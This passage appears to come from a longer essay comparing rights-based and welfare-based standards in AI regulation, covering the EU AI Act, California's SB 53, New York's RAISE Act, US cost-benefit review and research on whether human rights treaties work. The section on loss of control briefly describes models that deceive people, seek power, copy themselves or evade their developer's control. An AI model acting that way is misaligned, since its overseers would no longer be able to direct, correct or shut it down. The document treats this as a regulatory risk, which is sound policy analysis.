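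Many other systems count as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies, banks and some insurers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A bank using AI to judge creditworthiness would have to describe who might be harmed and how, how staff will supervise the system, and what happens if it goes wrong. It would not have to show that the system increases total welfare. These assessments were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

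### Systemic risk and loss of control

The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must report serious incidents and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale threats to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

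Druzin and colleagues argue that the act does not directly confront the risk of extinction, which is true of its wording. The preamble illustrates systemic risk with a chain of events that affects "an entire city" or community. But the same passage mentions models that are hard to control and models that copy themselves.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, is more explicit. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for instance because it deceives them or seeks power. A company deals with this risk roughly as follows:

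1. It works out how a loss of control could happen and tests the model for the abilities and tendencies that would make it possible.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with levels of risk that it defined in advance, allowing a margin for error.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or by delaying the release.

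The code lets each company define the level of risk it considers acceptable, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office, and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Officials who disagree with a company need only show a threat to public safety or to society, not that a particular person's rights are at stake. The act therefore covers existential risk on broader grounds than human rights alone, at least where the risk would come from a loss of control or from weapons.

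The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must still obey the act and show their compliance another way. The rules apply to models on the European market, so a company that trained a dangerous model elsewhere and never offered it in the EU would generally have no duties under them.

### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

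California's first attempt to regulate catastrophic risk, a bill called SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of comparable harm, such as cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

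- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

Under SB 53, the incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Human extinction caused by a model that evaded control would qualify. SB 53 covers much of existential risk without naming it, based on the number of deaths rather than on anyone's rights.

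SB 53's damage thresholds do not add up welfare as a utilitarian standard would. Suppose a cyberattack by an AI system kills 49 people and destroys $900 million of property. At $10 million per life, the total loss is $1.39 billion, yet the attack falls below both thresholds. An attack that kills nobody but destroys $1.01 billion of property exceeds one of them. The law also treats a threat to 51 people and a threat to eight billion as the same kind of risk, whereas a utilitarian would demand far greater precautions against the latter.

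SB 53's definition of a catastrophe covers rights violations only if they cause mass casualties or huge damage. It would not cover a model rejecting a million job applicants because of their race. California deals with such cases through civil rights law, including regulations on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a use that the Framework Convention might treat as exempt research. But California does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

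New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and drops the ban. It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

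Both states therefore considered banning dangerous models but settled for making companies disclose the dangers. The bans would have made it harder to avoid choosing a standard, because a court deciding whether a risk is unreasonable has to decide whether large benefits can excuse it. Utilitarians and defenders of rights may disagree about that, but both can justify requiring companies to publish a safety plan.

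### Cost-benefit review of federal rules

The US federal government comes closest to a welfare-maximising standard. President Bill Clinton's 1993 executive order requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of important regulations. Unless a statute requires otherwise, they should choose the approach that maximises net benefits. A White House office reviews their analysis. The order is not purely utilitarian, because it also lets agencies consider fairness and effects they cannot quantify.

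The official guidance, which dates from 2003, offers a way to deal with benefits that are hard to measure. An agency can calculate how large they would have to be for the rule to break even. Suppose a federal licensing system for AI would cost $3.4 billion. At $10 million per American life, extinction would cost $3,400 trillion. The system would break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by

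$3.4 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion = 1 in 1,000,000.

Officials would then only have to judge whether the reduction is likely to be larger than that, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

In principle, this review therefore covers existential risk, because of the expected deaths. But the analysis focuses on people in the United States, so most of humanity would count little, if at all. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has also required agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. This policy departs from a welfare-maximising standard because it can discourage a new rule even when the benefits far exceed the costs.

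The review also applies only when an agency issues a regulation. Much of federal policy on frontier AI has instead consisted of executive orders, voluntary agreements and demands on individual companies, none of which normally has to pass a cost-benefit test.

### Government access to new models

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

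The public does not know what test a model has to pass. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not disclose details of its testing framework. Export controls exist mainly to protect national security and foreign policy, so officials probably had those aims in mind. They may also have been worried about mass deaths, but the order's request for early access does not commit them to any measure of harm.

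Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of the tests could help a company game them or a criminal misuse a model. However, the government could publish its general standard without revealing the tests. Until it does, a company that has to withdraw a model cannot tell whether the decision was proportionate or whether officials considered the benefits users would lose. The arrangement is therefore hard to defend as legitimate under either standard, however dangerous the models are.

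### How the laws compare

| Instrument | Main standard | Existential risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Human rights and well-being, unranked | Not mentioned | Not binding |
| Framework Convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Only through existing rights, such as the right to life | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | Fundamental rights, health and safety | Partly, as a systemic risk | In force, with some duties still to come |
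| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Covered by the number of deaths | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Covered by the number of deaths | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US cost-benefit review | Net benefits | Covered in principle, through expected deaths | In force, but only for regulations |
| US access to new models | None published | Unknown | In use |

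Governments use different standards for different harms. They mostly use rights for everyday harms such as discrimination and surveillance, where the people affected can be identified. For catastrophes, California and New York measure harm in deaths and dollars. The EU is a partial exception, because its rules on systemic risk protect both rights and public safety.

This division does not mean that legislators become utilitarians when the stakes are high, because neither state requires a model's danger to be weighed against its benefits, as a utilitarian would do. A defender of human rights could regard both state laws as part of the duty to protect life, since they require companies to prepare for foreseeable threats. The thresholds determine which dangers companies must examine, but they do not set a limit on acceptable danger.

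Suppose a company concludes that its new model has a 1% chance of killing everyone. In California it could still release the model if it disclosed the risk and followed its own safety plan. If it had signed the EU's code, it would have to argue that 1% is acceptable, and the AI Office would be very unlikely to agree. A federal agency could cite the expected loss of $34 trillion calculated earlier to justify a regulation banning the model, but only if it had the legal power to propose such a rule.

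## Whether binding human rights law changes what states do

Most AI laws are too new for researchers to tell whether the laws change what governments and companies do. Human rights treaties have been in force for decades, so researchers can compare countries that ratified them with countries that did not. The results matter for Vöneky's position because she counts the legal force of human rights among their main advantages over utilitarianism.

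### Hathaway's study of 166 countries

The American legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years. She scored their records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. Lower scores are better in every row of this table:

| Treaty and measure | Average when ratified | Average when not ratified | Link with ratification after controls |
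|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention: genocide (0 to 5) | 0.074 | 0.093 | Worse in one version of the analysis, no clear difference in another |
| Torture Convention: torture (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.76 | Worse in one version of the analysis, no clear difference in another |
| Covenant on civil and political rights: unfair trials (1 to 4) | 2.15 | 2.42 | No clear difference |
| Covenant on civil and political rights: limits on civil liberties (1 to 7) | 3.77 | 4.66 | No clear difference |
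| Convention on women's political rights: share of men in parliament | 91% | 93% | No clear difference |

On average, countries that had ratified human rights treaties had better practices, but such countries may also be richer or more democratic. Hathaway therefore controlled for wealth, democracy, war, population, foreign aid and each country's score in the previous year, and found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better human rights practices. Governments in one of the worst categories for genocide, with an average of 64,000 to 128,000 killings, had ratified the Genocide Convention about as often (47%) as governments with no recorded genocide (about 50%).

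Hathaway suggests that governments get diplomatic credit for ratifying a treaty and face little punishment for breaking it. A dictator might ratify the Torture Convention to reduce foreign pressure and then keep torturing. But she warns that her results do not prove that treaties make things worse. Abusive governments may be more willing to ratify, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that ratify. The results for full democracies were somewhat better. Those that ratified the women's convention had more women in parliament than she would otherwise have expected, although those that ratified the Torture Convention had worse torture scores.

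Her comparison would also miss any benefit that treaties bring to countries that have not joined them. *Getting to Rights* (2013) found that international human rights documents strongly influenced which rights countries put in their constitutions, whether or not they had ratified them.

### Simmons on where treaties help

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons argues that treaties work mainly through people inside a country. Foreign governments have little reason to punish one another's abuses, but citizens can use a treaty to make demands in court, in parliament or on the street. India's National Commission for Women, for example, used the country's 1993 ratification of the convention on discrimination against women to press the government for specific programmes.

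Citizens need both a motive to demand the rights in a treaty and a chance of success. In a stable democracy they already have most of those rights, and in a stable dictatorship they risk prison for demanding them. Simmons therefore expected treaties to have the largest effects in countries between these extremes, including those that had moved towards democracy or away from it.

She tested this with statistics and with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. To separate the effect of ratifying from the reasons governments ratify, she predicted ratification partly from how many other countries in the region had already ratified. In countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, ratifying the covenant on civil and political rights was associated with an 11% increase in the average score for religious freedom. Trials also became fairer in these countries,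 although that effect was no longer visible after five years. She found no clear improvement on either measure in the other two groups.

Simmons later tested whether people care about such commitments. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2012), she reports asking opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia whether interrogators should follow rules against psychological abuse, even if this made intelligence harder to gather. Half of them also read that the Torture Convention, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. The results suggested that people who know about a legal commitment expect their government to keep it.

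### Hoffman's synthesis of 224 studies

A ten-year review of research on treaties, led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Canada, appeared in 2022. He recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

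*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion might improve them, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. This is discouraging for human rights treaties, because the UN committees that monitor them rely on reports and complaints.

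The synthesis is limited because it converted every result into a statistic that measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, which depends partly on how much data a study had. Its failure to find an average effect also does not rule out the benefits that Simmons found in some countries.

The two projects disagree most sharply about children. Simmons reports that children's rights improved after ratification, while Hoffman's team found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Child labour is a closer parallel to AI than torture is, because private employers cause much of the harm and the state's task is to regulate them. The conflicting results leave it unclear whether ratifying a treaty improves that regulation.

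Hoffman's team also found that treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing. Studies that measured effects from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. If this is right, the publicity and negotiations around a treaty may matter more than its legal force. A prominent non-binding declaration on AI might then achieve as much as a binding treaty, which would weaken one of Vöneky's reasons for preferring human rights to other standards.

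### Stricter monitoring

Most research on human rights relies on annual reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these reports have become stricter, as monitors look harder for abuses, look in more places and count more acts as abuse. Moore, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, adds that governments cut back on the worst abuses under pressure, and monitors then criticised them for less serious ones.

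Suppose a government tortures 100 people in 1985 and monitors discover 20% of the cases. In 2005 it tortures 60 people and monitors discover 50%. Recorded cases rise from 20 to 30, although torture has fallen by 40%. Many governments ratified treaties during these years, so ratification could appear to make abuse worse even if it helped.

Fariss built a statistical model that accounts for changes over time in the standard that monitors apply. With this correction, respect for human rights has improved, whereas the uncorrected scores had barely changed in 35 years. His later article, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, found that countries that ratify UN human rights treaties respect rights more when the scores are corrected this way. This removes much of the reason for thinking that treaties backfire.

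Fariss's correction does not establish that treaties caused the improvement in respect for rights. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that researchers who ignore long-term trends can mistake them for the effects of a treaty. If a country had been reducing torture for 20 years before it ratified and continued at the same pace, simply comparing the years before and after ratification would wrongly credit the treaty. The correction makes this problem more important, because both respect for rights and the number of ratifications now rise over time.

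David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute the correction itself. They argue that the improvement comes largely from including data on mass killings, which have become rarer, and is weak evidence about torture or political imprisonment. Fariss replied that they had provided little evidence that practices were not improving.

On this evidence, human rights treaties probably help in some countries, especially where citizens can use them, but nobody has shown that they have a large effect on average.

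### Why AI may be different

AI should be easier to monitor than torture, which can happen in any police station. Only a few companies train the most capable models, in very large data centres. Few countries would need to agree, which also helps. Poirier said that treaties among fewer than about five countries seem to have more effect than those with hundreds of members, perhaps because small groups are more committed or already think alike.

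Governments would also have a stronger reason to enforce an AI treaty than a human rights treaty. Hathaway points out that a state that abuses its own citizens does not directly threaten other states. As Simmons observes, no government would start abusing its own people because another government had broken a human rights treaty. Under a trade agreement, by contrast, Canada keeps its promises to the United States partly because it wants the United States to keep its own. An AI treaty could work the same way, with each side limiting its training runs for as long as the other does.

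But rivalry makes AI harder to regulate than torture, because a government that stops training AI might fall behind its rivals, while one that stops torturing prisoners usually does not. If it suspects that a rival is cheating on an agreement to stop training, its threat to resume could restart the race instead of preventing it. Hoffman's team found no measurable effect for security treaties either, although many of them also depend on mutual restraint.

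Simmons argues that governments rarely punish important trading partners or allies over human rights. In 2000, countries whose trade agreements included human rights clauses had an average national output of about $102 billion, compared with $469 billion for countries whose agreements did not. The countries that matter most for AI safety are powerful, and it is hard to imagine a group of governments imposing serious sanctions on both the United States and China for neglecting it.

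Regulating only a few companies does not guarantee success. A handful of firms dominate the global cigarette market, and the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty targets their product directly, but *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* found no evidence that the treaty had accelerated the worldwide decline in smoking.

### The covenant in American courts

The United States and China are outside the group of countries where Simmons found the clearest benefits. China has not ratified the covenant on civil and political rights. The United States ratified it in 1992, but the Senate declared that its main provisions were not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them in court unless Congress passes a law to implement them. In 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed that the covenant did not itself create obligations enforceable in the federal courts. The United States has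 also not accepted the UN Human Rights Committee's procedure for individual complaints.

A California resident who believes the government is failing to protect her from AI therefore cannot sue under the covenant or complain to the committee. Bassiouni, in *Reflections on the Ratification of the International Covenant*, notes that the covenant incorporates American constitutional approaches and terminology, so its content is hardly foreign to American judges. But Hathaway (2007) found that a treaty's effect depends largely on domestic enforcement, and there is very little enforcement of the covenant in the United States.

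The covenant could still have some political influence. Simmons expects little from treaties in stable democracies because their citizens already enjoy most of the rights concerned. But Americans lack protection from dangerous AI, so they have more reason to demand it than to demand fair trials. The United States must also report to the committee on how it applies the covenant. Creamer and Simmons describe evidence that such reporting is associated with better practice, partly because it gives domestic campaigners material to use. The committee could ask what the government has done about AI, and campaigners could quote the answer.

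### The record of cost-benefit analysis

Welfare-maximising standards also have to work in practice, and their results depend on who chooses the numbers. Under President Obama, US officials estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at roughly $40 to $50. The estimate fell to between $1 and $7 in President Trump's first term, then rose to $190 under President Biden. Much of the difference came from whether officials counted damage in other countries and how heavily they discounted future damage.

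The same choices would affect rules on AI. A benefit worth $1 trillion in 50 years is worth about $372 billion today at a discount rate of 2% a year, but only about $34 billion at 7%. An official could approve or reject the same rule by changing the rate, even if the evidence about AI stayed the same.

People can contest these numbers to some extent. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and courts sometimes reject their analysis. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of a ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly compared it with less burdensome measures. But the executive order that requires cost-benefit analysis creates no rights enforceable in court, so on its own it helps a claimant no more than the covenant does. Companies also know much more than the public about what a rule would cost them.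 A farmer in Kenya whom an American AI system might kill can submit a comment, but the analysis might not count her life.

Several studies have compared official forecasts with what happened. In 2000 the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson examined 28 regulations, most of them American, and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for three. Many forecasts were too high because a rule had reduced pollution less than planned. The benefits of those rules were probably smaller too, so the overestimates do not show that the rules were better value than expected.

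A White House review in 2005 compared forecast and actual ratios of benefits to costs for 47 federal rules. It counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 25% of the actual ratio:

| Forecast ratio of benefits to costs | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| Too high | 22 |
| Accurate | 11 |
| Too low | 14 |

Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts were accurate, even by this generous test. In 2021, Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester examined 2,062 public investments, such as railways and dams, and also found that they tended to cost more and deliver less than planners had predicted.

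These errors, like errors in estimates of extinction risk, matter less when a rule's benefits are many times its costs. But all these studies concerned outcomes that researchers could measure afterwards. If humanity survives the century, nobody will be able to tell whether the risk of extinction was 1% or 0.01%, so officials cannot learn from their mistakes as railway planners can.

It is also uncertain whether cost-benefit analysis changes what governments do. In 2008 the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock found little evidence that it had substantially improved American regulation. A utilitarian who cites Hathaway against human rights law therefore faces a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis, the usual method of applying utilitarianism.

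### Whether an ineffective standard can be justified

A standard can be justified even if people often violate it. A city with many murders still has good reason to forbid murder. When a government tortures a prisoner after ratifying the Torture Convention, the prisoner can complain that it broke the promise it made in the treaty as well as a moral duty. Lawyers normally think a rule remains valid when somebody breaks it, as long as the legal system as a whole functions, although Hathaway reports the sceptical view that law with no effect on behaviour is not really law.

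Customary law is more vulnerable, because states create it partly through their conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that when a state breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, it confirms the rule. So a government that tortures secretly and denies it does little damage to the ban on torture. The American government's open objection to a duty to protect life does more damage to the claim that custom imposes that duty.

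The evidence also weakens the argument that ratification shows a worldwide consensus. If some governments ratified only to gain diplomatic credit, their ratification shows little about what they accept. Vöneky can still argue that they should keep their promise, but she cannot treat each of the covenant's 175 parties as a sincere supporter of its values.

Effectiveness matters most for the legitimacy of particular regulations. Suppose a treaty limits the size of AI training runs and only one country obeys it. If companies elsewhere carry on and the danger stays as great, the limit fails the proportionality test, and that country cannot justify it to its own researchers. A treaty with reliable inspections would be easier to justify, even if it restricted research just as much. Human rights could remain the right standard for judging both treaties but support only the second.

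Poor results count more directly against cost-benefit analysis, because the main reason to use it is that it leads to better decisions. They do not refute utilitarianism, which can recommend whatever method works best, including fixed rights that officials may not reweigh. But a utilitarian would then need evidence that those rights improve people's lives. If she found that a human rights treaty did no good, she would have no reason to keep it, whereas Vöneky would still have a reason to demand that governments obey it.
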